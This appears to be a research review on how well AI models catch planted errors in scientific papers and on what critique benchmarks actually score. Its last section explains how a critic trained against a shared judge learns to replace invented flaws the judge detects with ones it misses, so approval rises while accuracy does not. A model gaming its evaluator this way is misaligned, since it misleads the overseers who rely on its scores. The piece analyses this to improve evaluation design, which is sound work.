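These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. Part of the spread at ten guesses comes from how many passages the models returned, since the differences at three guesses are much smaller. The scores also don't measure what share of all such errors the models would miss, because the filter had already removed those that the inserting model could find. The filter lowers a model's score most when the model searches for errors it inserted itself. GPT-5 found 44.0% of Gemini's errors in ten guesses but only 30.9% of its own. Xi, Rao and colleagues therefore left out such pairings when they ranked the models.

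### One hundred planted errors in psychology papers

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, drawing on a list of 62 kinds of error. The models found nearly all the errors in his first set, so he made the test harder by also deleting important information, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure.

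GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort caught 71 of the 100 errors, the most of any system. The commercial tool Reviewer3 caught the fewest, 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times didn't uncover additional errors, so the improvement came from combining different systems. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system mentioned it.

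Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrote 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and caught 71 errors. Nobody checked whether the rest of its comments were right, and some probably point out real problems in the original papers. The eleven systems he ranks wrote 3,641 comments in total, so anyone combining them would have to read about 364 per paper, many of them duplicates.

With 100 planted errors, a score of 71 is compatible with a true rate between about 61% and 79%, and Litvak warns against reading much into small differences. A language model decided which comments matched a planted error, and he checked only some of its decisions. He also spread the errors evenly across categories, while real papers may contain far more of the kinds that systems miss.

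*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found a similar rate in papers from eight subject areas. The best system, which also used GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of the planted errors, and six models together caught 83.3%. The agreement between the two studies is encouraging, but both used planted errors.

### What critique benchmarks score

Public benchmarks for critics score different things, so a critic can do well on one and badly on another. CriticBench scores the verdict, which according to *RealCritic* (2025) means that a poor critique counts as good whenever its verdict is right. RealCritic judges a critique by the corrected solution it leads to. It also tests models on their own answers and over several rounds. CodeCriticBench scores verdicts on code and adds ratings on more detailed criteria.

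According to *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), in ProcessBench a model must identify the first wrong step in a math solution or conclude that every step is right. The score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. The full version of MR-Ben also requires the model to explain the error and correct it.

The harmonic mean prevents a model from scoring well by approving everything. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an older 72-billion-parameter model accepted 97.3% of the sound olympiad solutions but found the first error in only 19.5% of the flawed ones. Its ordinary average would be 58.4, but its harmonic mean is 32.5. The paper's own 14-billion-parameter critic averaged 75.8 over the four parts of ProcessBench. The comparison doesn't include the strongest current models.

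Newer benchmarks test models on other subjects. On *LSR-Ben* (2026), which covers logic and science, GPT-5.5 scored 58.9 and Gemini-3.8-flash 64.4 in their slower modes. General language models tended to report too many errors, while models trained to score steps tended to overlook them. On *AgentProcessBench* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash-Preview labeled 81.6% of an agent's steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of runs. It seems harder to identify where an error began than to recognize the damage it causes later.

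Scoring the text of a critique is harder, and the scoring method can change how models rank. On *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025), GPT-5 came first when a model judged the code reviews, but Claude Sonnet 4 did much better than GPT-5 when fixed rules compared the reviews' locations, meaning and defects with a reference.

The test in *EnGRICH* matches a critique's claims one to one with a list of points from human feedback. The score is 2M / (a + h), where M is the total strength of the matches, a is the number of claims and h is the number of points on the list. A critique that covers both points on a two-point list and adds two other claims scores 4/6, or 0.67. It would have received the maximum score under the reward used in training. The test therefore discourages padding, but it penalizes a true point that the human missed as much as an invented one.

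| What the benchmark scores | Examples | What a high score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | CriticBench | False reasons |
| Location of the error | ProcessBench, *LSR-Ben*, *AgentProcessBench* | A wrong explanation of the right step |
| Text of the critique | *CodeFuse-CR-Bench*, the test in *EnGRICH* | Mistakes by the judge or gaps in the reference |
| Revision | *RealCritic* | A repair that owes nothing to the critique |

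### When the reward and the test share a judge

If the same judge supplies the training reward and the test score, the test can't reveal the judge's errors. Suppose that before training, 70 of a critic's 100 critiques are accurate and 30 contain an invented flaw. The judge approves all the accurate critiques but detects only 20 of the invented flaws, so it approves 80 critiques in total. Training then teaches the critic to replace the kinds of invented flaw the judge detects with kinds it misses. If 70 critiques are still accurate after training and the judge misses all 30 invented flaws, its approval rate rises from 80% to 100% while the critic's accuracy stays at 70%.

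Using a different judge for the test helps only if it doesn't share those errors. The reference can also introduce the same problem. In the test of *EnGRICH*, GPT-5.5 both turns the human feedback into a list of points and decides which claims match those points, so any mistake it makes in interpreting the feedback will also affect the scores.

The final test should also play no part in revision. In *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), each method uses its own signal to decide whether to keep a revision, and none receives feedback from the final evaluator.

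The most direct check is to have people read a random sample of the critiques the judge approved. In the example above, about 15 of every 50 would contain an invented flaw.
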